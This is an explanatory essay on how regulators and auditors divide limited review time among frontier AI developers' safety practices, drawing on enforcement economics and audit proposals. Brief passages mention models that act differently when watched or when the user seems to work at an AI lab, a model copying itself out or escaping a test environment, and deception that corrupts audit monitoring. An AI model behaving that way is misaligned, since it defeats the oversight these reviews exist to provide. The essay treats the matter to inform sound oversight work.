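# How regulators divide their scrutiny among AI developers' safety practices

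## What is examined, and why not all of it in depth

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and laws usually identify such companies by how much computation they have used to train a model. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and watch for misuse, among other safety measures. Governments increasingly want somebody outside the company to check that work. California and the European Union already regulate it, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains their rules for company staff. A similar New York law takes effect at the start of 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in the US Congress in early December 2026, each of which would create a new regulator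 inside the Commerce Department.

No regulator or auditor has the staff to examine everything equally closely. Tiered review uses a stated rule to decide which developers or practices an examiner looks at in depth and which lightly. Without such a rule, scrutiny is still uneven, because examiners run out of time before they can look at everything in depth.

### What developers do for safety

Most large American developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards on released models, eleven described protection against theft, and eight named conditions for halting development.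 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the frameworks share an outline but differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they call for tests, and the extent of their commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, published a newer and wider survey, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June, and examines conduct as well as policy documents. Three of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) had published no framework.

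A safety practice is one distinct thing a developer does to limit harm. Eight of them cover most of what the surveys and the laws describe on severe risks:

- Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do great damage. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons.
- Safeguards against misuse stop customers from drawing on such capabilities. A developer may run a classifier, a second program that reads requests and blocks those about building a weapon.
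- Alignment testing checks whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Testers may look for a model that behaves well only when it has signs that someone is watching.
- Model-weight security protects the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, since anyone who copies them has the model. A developer may let only a few employees reach the weights and log every transfer.
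- Limits on internal deployment govern the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use rather than after it.
- Containment of training and test environments keeps a model from reaching outside systems while it learns or while somebody tests it. Six companies that had signed a White House accord agreed to announce, by the end of 2026, controls against models entering systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
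- Incident response is what a developer does once something has gone wrong. The European Union's code of practice for these models requires a report that traces the root cause of a serious incident.
- Governance settles who in the company can say no. At Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body can halt a release independently of the executives.

An outsider can learn much more from documents about some of these practices than about others. Reading a whistleblower policy carefully reveals a fair amount, though not whether employees trust it. Documents are less useful for judging containment, which depends on how the machines are actually running. A company's description of its test environment as sealed can be largely accurate and still miss one open connection.

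### Four ways to examine one practice

In a light review, reviewers mostly read what the developer has written about itself, while in a deep review they gather their own evidence through tests, records and interviews. The AI Safety Index is a broad but light review by this definition, because its seven reviewers graded nine companies on public material and on survey answers from five of them.

Reviews differ in purpose as well as depth. A compliance review checks whether a developer does what its own framework or the law requires, while an adequacy review judges whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. Model-weight security illustrates the difference because California and the European Union regulate it differently.

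California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it protects unreleased weights and to follow what it has published. Kodama and Chen put the maximum fine at one million dollars per violation. An examiner therefore has reason to focus on whether the developer complied. The European code requires a developer to name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include non-state outsiders and insiders, and the code counts a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider. The developer must then take measures adequate to keep those attackers out, so someone has to judge what is adequate.

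Here is what an examiner might do in each case:

| | Light review | Deep review |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Read the security section of the framework and the developer's statement that it followed it | Inspect access logs, interview engineers and test whether the promised controls are running |
| Adequacy review | Read the same section and judge whether the measures it describes would stop the named attackers | Have a skilled team try to steal the weights with every promised control in place |

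A developer can pass the top row and fail the bottom one. If its framework promises only to restrict access to "authorised staff", and two thousand people are authorised, the developer complies fully but the weights are still easy to steal. The Future of Life Institute complains that company frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker, which leaves a compliance reviewer little to hold the company to.

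Developers also change their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the published frameworks and checks whether readers could learn what had changed from the developer's own account of the revision. By a strict standard, these accounts failed to disclose 64% of the 392 material changes they accompanied. The figure drops to 30% if a developer gets credit for mentioning the general class of commitment without saying how it changed. Of all material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In one case, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document when it issued version 3.0 of its framework, and its account of the revision did not connect the two.

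These numbers warrant some caution because Zhu designed the coding scheme and settled the disputed cases, the independent checks came from language models, and the coders disagreed most about the line between announced and half-announced changes. But changing the coder moved the rates by only a few points, so the main problem remains. An auditor who works only from the current text treats each unannounced change as the new baseline, so a developer could weaken a promise without announcing it and still pass a compliance review months later.

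*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) leans toward concentrating on adequacy. It recommends that regulators begin with broad principles and closely oversee how developers meet them, partly on the explicit assumption that regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. Both assumptions can be true, but the second makes adequacy harder for regulators to review, because judging whether a safeguard would work takes more skill than checking that it is in place.

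### Why deep review is scarce

The most obvious shortage is of people. In the September 2026 *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and that any role without a counterpart among the auditors goes unaudited. If he is right, even a single deep review needs a team with skills as varied as the developer's.

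Governments may not be able to fill the gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. This evidence is indirect, since a survey of public arrangements doesn't count competent examiners, but it fits what people in the field report. California has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify them. It concludes that the state will need a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

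Demand for specialists who can assess AI developers is rising fast. The six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. One of the three bills in Congress would place government evaluators inside the companies. The other two rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI developers. All these schemes would probably recruit from largely the same specialists.

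Secrecy makes each review slower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. A full description of how a company guards its weights, for example, would be useful to a thief. Auditors therefore need private access, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant it through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. Interviews take up the time of the developer's engineers as well as the auditor's, so hiring more auditors would reduce the shortage but not end it.

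An examiner can't learn how a model treats ordinary users just by asking it questions, because the model may answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied whom the model appeared to be talking to. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

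Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. Financial auditors typically report once a year on a year that has ended, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. The written policies change quickly too. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework in February 2026, two more versions in April, another in May and a fifth after that. The framework would therefore have been replaced four times during a year-long audit that started in February.

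### Which developers, and which practices

An examiner with too little time faces two separate choices: which developers to examine closely, and which practices to examine closely within one developer.

Most existing law sorts developers into tiers. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on companies above set levels of training computation and revenue, and the European Union also uses a computation threshold. Ziosi lists which companies should be subject to such policies among the design choices California makes at the start of implementation. Companies above the thresholds have duties covering most of the eight practices, but the legal texts give examiners much less guidance on how to divide a limited number of weeks among those practices. That choice is the main subject here.

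Choosing which practices to examine within one developer is harder, in at least one respect, than choosing between developers. The engineers who prepare for a deep review of weight security may be the same ones who would otherwise be checking the test environments, whereas a close review of one developer takes no time directly from another's safety staff. The practices also depend on each other. If a model can break out of a badly sealed test environment and copy itself elsewhere, a thorough review of the defences against human thieves will miss one way the weights can leave the developer's control.

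The cases from AI, banking, public procurement and aviation bear on three questions about this choice. The first is whether an examiner should look most closely where the possible harm is greatest, where the developer's own account is least reliable, or where a close look is most likely to change something. The second is whether firms respond. Attention-following is a firm's tendency to improve what the examiner looks at because the examiner looks at it. If this tendency is strong, choosing what to review deeply also means choosing what will improve. The third is what happens to the practices that get only a light review. They may stay as they were, or there may be displacement, in which firms put less effort into the areas examined less or move risky activity into them. For example, a developer might tighten its controls on a public release but let its own staff use the same model with hardly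 any controls.

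## A worked example of dividing review time

The size of the harm, the unreliability of the developer's own account and the chance of changing something need not be rival grounds for a close look. If the developer does not react to the examiner at all, they multiply into a single rule. The next hour of review should go wherever it removes the most expected harm:

*expected harm removed = likelihood of a flaw × harm from the flaw × chance that the hour finds and fixes it*

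Suppose, with invented numbers, that an examiner puts the likelihood of a serious flaw at 30% for model-weight security and 20% for containment of test environments, and the harm from either flaw at 100 units. An hour of review has a 2% chance of finding and fixing the flaw in weight security, if it exists, because there are many routes to check. The chance for containment is 5%. The hour would therefore prevent an expected 0.3 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.6 units of harm if spent on weight security and 0.2 × 100 × 0.05 = 1 unit if spent on containment. It should go to containment, even though weight security is more likely to have a flaw. Examiners do the easy checks first, so each further hour on containment is less likely to succeed. Once that chance drops below 3%, the next hour should go to weight security.

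This rule suits a developer that would have the same flaws whether or not anyone looked, but regulators need a different calculation for one that is more careful when it is more likely to be caught.

### When the developer weighs the penalty against the cost

Economists have studied that kind of firm mostly through pollution control. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, surveys the work and starts from a model that goes back to Gary Becker in 1968. The firm treats a fine like any other cost of doing business. It complies only if compliance costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. For a safety practice that costs *c* to do properly, with a penalty *F* for skipping it, the developer does the work if

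*chance of detection × F ≥ c*

Suppose a developer has four practices, each costing it *c*, and the examiner has 13 units of review time. A deep review takes 10 units and always finds a skipped practice. A light review takes 1 unit and finds it with probability 0.1. The examiner has time for one deep review and three light ones. Assume that a second light review of the same practice adds nothing, since the examiner would be reading the same documents again. The developer knows how the examiner will choose, and it can't repair a skipped practice once the review begins.

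Suppose the penalty is 4*c*. If the examiner announces which practice will get the deep review, the expected penalty for skipping that practice is 4*c*, so the developer does it properly. For each of the other three, the expected penalty is only 0.1 × 4*c* = 0.4*c*, so the developer skips them.

Now the examiner picks the practice for deep review at random, after the developer has made its choices. Each practice has a one-in-four chance of a deep review and a three-in-four chance of a light one, so the chance of detection is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. The expected penalty is 0.325 × 4*c* = 1.3*c*, so the developer does all four practices properly. The examiner uses no more review time than before.

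If the penalty is halved to 2*c*, the same draw secures nothing, because the expected penalty is only 0.325 × 2*c* = 0.65*c*. An announced review still secures its one target, but the examiner can do better by naming two candidates in advance and drawing between them. Each candidate then has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 chance of detection and an expected penalty of 1.1*c*, so the developer does both and skips the other two.

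The same calculation gives the smallest penalty at which each scheme works:

| Deep review goes to | Chance of detection per candidate | Penalty needed | Practices secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One announced practice | 1 | *c* | 1 |
| A draw between two | 0.55 | 1.82*c* | 2 |
| A draw among three | 0.40 | 2.5*c* | 3 |
| A draw among all four | 0.325 | 3.08*c* | 4 |

Concentrating review time works better when the penalty is weak, and spreading it works better when the penalty is strong. If a weak penalty is spread over every practice, the threat to each is too small to make the developer carry it out. With a strong penalty, an announced deep review puts a threat of 4*c* on a practice when *c* would have been enough, so most of the threat is wasted.

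Lazear (2006) drew a similar lesson about schools in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, using the deterrence of speeding drivers as a metaphor. He concluded that incentives need to be concentrated on people whose costs of action are high, so pupils who find learning costly should be told in advance exactly what an exam will cover. In the example above, only the ratio of penalty to cost matters, so a costly practice and a weak penalty pose the same problem. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) found that random bursts of unusually heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police forces that want the lowest possible crime rate, because thin surveillance everywhere may deter nobody.

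The examiner can make some practices more likely to be drawn than others. Suppose the penalty is 4*c* and one of the four practices costs 2*c*. With an even draw, the expected penalty for skipping a practice is 1.3*c*, so the developer skips the expensive one. If the examiner raises that practice's chance of a deep review to 46% and gives the others 18% each, the developer does all four. Similarly, in their study of pollution enforcement on a limited budget, Garvie and Keeler find that in most circumstances the regulator devotes a larger share of its resources to firms with higher abatement costs.

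These results depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that a deep review catches every skipped practice. Reviews of real developers will miss some. With a penalty of 4*c*, the even draw among four still works if deep reviews catch 70% of skipped practices, but fails below that. If the examiner announces the result of the draw months ahead, the developer can tidy up the chosen practice, and the draw becomes an announced review. Surprise is easier to arrange for access logs, which already record the past month's activity, than for interviews, which have to be scheduled with engineers.

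Concealment gives the examiner a reason to prefer rare deep reviews to frequent light ones. The survey describes a model by Heyes in which firms can spend money to make themselves hard to inspect, for instance by keeping clean but unused sections of a plant for inspectors to sample. More thorough inspections reduce the payoff from such tricks and more frequent ones increase it, so inspecting more often can increase pollution. The result assumes that thoroughness defeats concealment, which seems plausible for an AI developer too. A company could keep one well-run test environment to show visitors, and a reviewer who reads its description would learn nothing about the others.

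### Practices that share staff

The developer in the example does safety work only when a penalty forces it to. Real safety teams do plenty of it without any threat, and a poorly targeted review can take time away from that work. Economists' standard account of how this happens is about pay rather than regulation.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. The article mentions a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to the statewide tests.

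In the model, the employee puts effort into a rewarded task until the cost of a little more effort equals the reward for it. What happens to the other tasks depends on whether effort on one makes effort on the other harder or easier. Take two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, and an employee who does not mind risk. The formula for the best reward then reduces to

*reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)*

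*B₁* and *B₂* are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C₁₂* is how much harder extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and *C₂₂* is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the employee does more of it. The fraction is how much unmeasured work is lost for each extra hour of measured work.

Suppose an hour of measured work is worth 10 and an hour of unmeasured work is worth 8. If each extra hour of measured work takes half an hour from unmeasured work, the best reward is 10 − 4 = 6. If the tasks are complements, so that each extra hour of measured work adds half an hour of unmeasured work, the best reward is 10 + 4 = 14. If the tasks compete as in the first case but unmeasured work is worth 25 an hour, the best reward is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, so the employer would gain by discouraging the measured task even though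 it is useful.

An expected penalty for skipping a practice works much like a reward for doing it, so the argument also applies to deep reviews. Weight security and containment compete for time when the same engineers handle both, but work on one can also improve the other. If the engineers start logging every outgoing network connection to satisfy the weight-security reviewer, the same log will show when a model connects to something outside its test environment. An examiner therefore needs to know who does the work and with which tools, which a list of practices ranked by danger doesn't show. Data from the audits of Chilean public procurement, discussed later, provide a test of such shifts in effort.

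Holmstrom and Milgrom go further and show that the best contract may contain no reward for measured work. They imagine a homeowner hiring a builder. Finishing on time is easy to measure, but attention to detail is not, and the job is worthless without it. If the builder can move effort freely between the two, any bonus for speed draws all of it away from detail, so a fixed price is best. This holds only if the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Whether a regulator should hold back from a deep review for similar reasons depends on how much safety work the developer would do unprompted. If the developer would do none, there is no such work for concentrated scrutiny to reduce.

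Their theory also suggests a remedy, which is to put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another, so that they no longer compete for one person's attention. A regulator could ask a developer to keep a containment team that doesn't prepare for weight-security reviews. That would protect the engineers' time, though managers could still move money from one team to the other.

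Scrutiny of one party can also reduce another's effort, if the second counts on the first to make up the difference. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. With simple numbers in their equations, each invests 0.5 in safety when there is no regulation, and the product reaches a safety level of 1. If the law requires only the specialist to deliver at least 0.9, the model builder earns more by investing nothing, because it knows the specialist will have to reach 0.9 alone. The final product is then less safe than it would be without the law.

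Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards on both parties avoid this. They study which companies to regulate, and the numbers above assume a fixed, even split of revenue, but two teams in one company could behave similarly. If the team testing a model's alignment knows that the model's release safeguards will get a deep review, it may feel less need to be thorough.

### Closer scrutiny after a violation

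Once the penalty falls below *c*, even certain detection does not make the developer comply. Polluters comply more often than this suggests. Heyes cites figures for Connecticut, where firms complied most of the time even though about 800 notices of violation in an average year led to 21 penalties, averaging $221.

In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Harrington (1988) modeled regulators that sort firms by their record. They rarely inspect firms in good standing and punish a violation mainly by moving the firm to a stricter group. A firm in that group faces more inspections and larger fines, but it can return to good standing by complying. It therefore has reason to comply both to avoid a fine and to regain lighter treatment.

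Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea on 114 students. In the lenient group, the probability of inspection was 0.2 and the fine was 50. In the strict group, the probability was 0.5 and the fine was 300. In one version, compliance cost 200 per round, more than the strict group's expected fine of 150, so a player who thought only about the current round would never comply. But when inspectors found a player in the strict group complying, that player had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group. If each round counts for nine-tenths of the one before, always violating costs a player in the strict group 1,500 in total, while complying until release and then violating again costs about 877.

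The students responded to the chance of release, but much less than the model predicts. With a 90% chance, they violated in 37% of their strict-group decisions, although the model predicts none. When Cason and Gangadharan cut the chance to 10%, the rate rose only to 49%, although the model predicts 100%.

Evidence from real plants also suggests that escalation matters. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) used plants' actual behaviour to estimate a model of how plants and an environmental regulator respond to each other. Their simulation of an untried policy suggests that ending escalation while holding fines constant would raise pollution damages by 164%. Raymond (1999) objects that Harrington's original result relies heavily on assuming that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Neither assumption holds for AI developers.

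In the four-practice example, escalation works like a larger fine. With a penalty of 2*c*, an even draw among all four practices secures none. If getting caught also brings a year of deep reviews that the developer would pay another 1.08*c* to avoid, the total penalty reaches 3.08*c* and the same draw secures all four. The examiner needs enough reserve staff to make that threat believable.

Regulators can also bargain across practices. In *Regulatory dealing* (1999), by Heyes and Rickman, an agency tolerates violations in some areas to get compliance in others. Suppose compliance costs 15 in each of two areas and the maximum penalty is 10 in each. If the regulator punishes every violation, the firm complies in neither area, because it would rather pay 20 in penalties than spend 30 on compliance. If the regulator offers to overlook violations in one area in return for compliance in the other,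 the firm spends 15 to avoid the 20 in penalties. The same offer reduces compliance when complying costs less than 10 in each area, because the firm would otherwise have complied in both.

Both schemes achieve partial compliance by tolerating violations. In the version of Harrington's scheme just described, a player following the best strategy would violate about 69% of the time. That may be acceptable for a pollutant whose damage builds up gradually, but if a developer's model weights are stolen, later compliance can't recover them. Escalation suits practices in which early failures are small and visible, such as filing incident reports on time.

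### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

The example treats all four practices as guarding against equal harm, which they don't. Harm to the public doesn't appear in the inequality that decides whether a developer complies. It matters when the examiner can't secure compliance with every practice and has to choose which to give up, and it matters more if nobody knows what the penalty is really worth to the developer. Suppose one practice guards against a harm of 100 and the others against 20, 10 and 10. An examiner who believes the penalty is worth 4*c* gives all four the same chance of review. If it is really worth 3*c*, the expected penalty for skipping a practice is 0.975*c*, and the developer skips all four, including the one that guards against the greatest harm.

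An uneven draw protects against that mistake by giving the most dangerous practice a one-in-two chance of the deep review and each of the other three a one-in-six chance. At a penalty of 4*c*, this is just enough to secure all four. If the penalty is weaker, the most dangerous practice stays secure down to 1.82*c*. For an examiner unsure how strong the penalty is, this looks better than either an announced target or an even draw.

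Penalties for AI developers look weak on paper. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If that were all a developer stood to lose by skipping a practice, announcing a deep review of the practice could get the developer to follow it at a cost of up to $1 million. Choosing one of four practices for deep review at random, with equal odds, could do so only for practices costing up to $325,000, and a few experienced security engineers probably cost more than that in a year. Based on the fine alone, California should concentrate its deep review on one practice. But a published finding that a company had protected its weights badly could also drive away customers, and nobody has a good estimate of how much the company would lose.

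The fine is also tiny beside the losses from a catastrophe, but this matters less than it seems, because a penalty imposed before any harm occurs only has to exceed the cost of the practice divided by the chance of detection. Liability after a catastrophe is more strictly limited, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Heyes reports evidence that some American corporations lower that limit further by putting their most hazardous activities into subsidiaries with few assets. Larger fines would help up to a point. In several models in his survey, firms spend more on lawyers as penalties rise, and in some of these models they end up polluting more.

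A more basic problem is that developers don't know about many of their own flaws. A penalty can't make a company close a network connection it believes is already closed, although it may make the company look harder. For such flaws, the rule from the start of this section applies again, and the examiner should spend the hour where it is most likely to get something serious found and fixed.

Penalties can discourage firms from reporting problems. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which pollution-control machines sometimes fail by accident and firms are supposed to report the failures. If the fine is too heavy, firms keep quiet and leave the machines broken. The remedy is to lower the penalty for reported faults and raise it for hidden ones. Likewise, a developer that finds a flaw in its test environment should be better off reporting it than hoping the next draw selects something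 else for review.

The rule for unknown flaws requires an estimate of how common they are. Targeted reviews can't provide one because examiners choose targets where they already expect trouble. Official compliance figures can't either because, as Heyes points out, "compliant" usually means only that the agency hasn't shown otherwise. He cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency, that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits were in fact fully compliant.

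Random deep reviews give an unbiased estimate even when some practices are more likely to be selected than others. The examiner weights each result by the inverse of that practice's chance of selection, which works as long as no practice has a chance of zero. If light reviewers have already looked at the same practices, the deep reviews also show how often a light review misses a flaw. The 0.1 in the example is a guess, and an examiner could replace it with a measurement made this way.

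With so few frontier developers, the estimates would be rough for years. If each of six developers received one random deep review a year, the regulator would have six results annually. Even if all six were clean, the true share of flawed practices could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. After five years and thirty clean reviews, that upper limit would fall to about 10%, provided the practices hadn't changed much.

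## Proposals for auditing AI developers at different depths

A regulator that has the resources for one deep review per developer each year must also decide how much of the company to review. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company and state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy chief at OpenAI and has a stake in the idea because he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that advocates such audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute has plans for pilot audits but isn't trying to become the auditor itself. Some of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI models and would probably gain work if audits became common.

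### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how sure an auditor is of a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is good news for the company. An auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues sketch four levels:

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
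| Access | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; organisation chart; signed statements | Partial view of how key systems work inside; samples of logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Full view of all models, training data and safety-related communications | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections |
| Methods | Private capability tests; limited attacks on safeguards; a few interviews | Rerunning some of the company's tests; extensive attacks on safeguards; comparing decision records with policy | Automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; physical tests of hardware; bounties for whistleblowers |
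| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |
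| Cannot detect | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden systems | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues give rough cost estimates, with a single figure for the top two levels. They think AAL-4 is infeasible today, so there is no actual AAL-4 cost to compare with the estimate. They recommend at least AAL-1 for every frontier developer and want the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. These recommendations set levels for whole developers. They leave open which level each practice within a company should get, although Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels for risks that cause more concern.

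AAL-1 combines a deep review of one practice with a light review of most others. The auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, but rely largely on the company's statements about matters such as internal deployment. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing gave no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding would provide little information about the company's other systems.

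At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they can't examine every area. They assume that the areas they sample represent the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A good result therefore depends heavily on how they choose the sample.

Suppose a developer's staff use 40 internal tools built on its models, and ten of the tools give a model access it shouldn't have. The auditor examines five. If the auditor picks them at random, there is a 22% chance that none of the five has this problem. If the company suggests which five to examine, the chance could be close to 100%. Random selection also requires a complete list of tools, and an AAL-2 audit can't reliably detect systems the company has left off the list.

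The assumption that the sampled tools resemble the others is even weaker if the developer knows which tools the auditor will examine and fixes those first.

At AAL-3, the whole company is open to examination by default. Auditors compare its total computing use with the training runs it has declared, so a large undeclared run should show up as unexplained computing time. They still assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 removes most of that trust. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards.

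### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything in the audit and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that someone treats a part as if it were enough to judge the whole. It can happen in at least four ways:

- Portfolio blindness: auditors look at the most visible or best-behaved system. They might find the public chatbot well controlled while employees use a research model with much wider permissions.
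- Configuration drift: the company changes the software around a model after the audit. If it relaxes the threshold at which a filter blocks requests, the old test results may no longer apply.
- Non-compositional safety: parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model might refuse to help with a cyberattack but assist someone who splits the work into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts.
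- Boundary mismatch: auditors test the defences that customers meet and miss weaker ones behind them. A company may run a well-guarded public service while storing its weights carelessly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public safeguards.

These errors are a problem for any examiner who reviews a few practices deeply. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, focus on what is easiest to read instead of what matters most for risk.

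Their survey of practice as of December 2025 fits that warning. Outside assessments focused on what models could do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception, with much less attention to governance or platform-wide controls. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user and so could test almost nothing but the model, which may explain this focus better than drift does.

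The written rules cover more ground than the assessments did. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies, two American state laws and the European code against four categories of risk:

| Risk category | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | European code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Unintended behaviour by AI systems | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
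| Information security | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Harm from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

Information security is the only category that all three groups of documents cover fully, but that coverage is little evidence that anyone examines developers' actual practices. Brundage and colleagues found that outside checks on AI-specific security problems, including the protection of model weights, were far less developed than ordinary corporate security audits.

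### Matching the review to the speed of change

An annual audit wastes effort on some practices and comes too late for others if its findings go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each practice or system according to how quickly it changes. They suggest a deep assessment of governance, safety culture and incident response once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as system settings and the behaviour of the public service.

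Applying the rule may mean splitting a practice in two. For example, the policy on who can access the model weights might change once a year, so an annual review would suit it. The list of accounts with access could change every week, so it would need an automatic check.

Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lose their force automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. An auditor who approved a model with a particular filter would flag or downgrade the approval if the company removed the filter. Deciding which changes count is difficult because a developer may adjust its systems constantly, and experts haven't agreed on how large a change should require a new review. Even a practice that rarely changes may deserve frequent checks if a failure would be catastrophic.

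### Compliance reviews in three sizes

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set a narrower task. They cover compliance but not adequacy, and they focus on voluntary reviews, so the company decides how ambitious to be. Their three variants leave different things unexamined:

| Variant | Evidence | Standard of comparison | Left unexamined |
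|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Public statements, organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | The framework's own wording | Whether procedures exist below board level and whether staff follow them |
| More ambitious | Also internal procedures and reports, plus staff interviews | A short list of specific controls | Most direct observation of daily work, and whether safeguards hold up under the reviewer's own tests |
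| Comprehensive | Also observed workflows, system logs and tests of live systems | A detailed list of specific controls | Controls outside the sample, sources the company withholds, and whether the framework is good enough |

In the minimalist variant, one of the Big Four accounting firms does a light review whenever the company chooses, and the company publicly acknowledges that the review took place. The company doesn't commit to delaying any work if the reviewer finds violations. In the more ambitious variant, a specialist AI evaluation firm joins the accountants, the review happens every year, and the company agrees to hold back certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in a few key areas.

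In the comprehensive variant, the company translates each promise into controls that a reviewer can check. For example, a company might promise to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.) Homewood and colleagues imagine five controls for this promise, including two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls, so a failure in any of them could be detected, as with the random draw among four practices. But a company could appoint both monitors and hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case.

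A comprehensive compliance review may therefore collect as much evidence as an AAL-2 audit but answer a much narrower question. For example, the reviewer has no reason to examine internal deployment if the framework doesn't mention it.

Homewood and colleagues also warn that regularly scheduled reviews encourage "review-time behavior", in which staff temporarily change what they do around the expected date. Tying reviews to releases could make this effect useful, because staff would be most careful when a mistake could do the most damage. But problems may go unnoticed during long gaps between releases.

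### One budget spent in two ways

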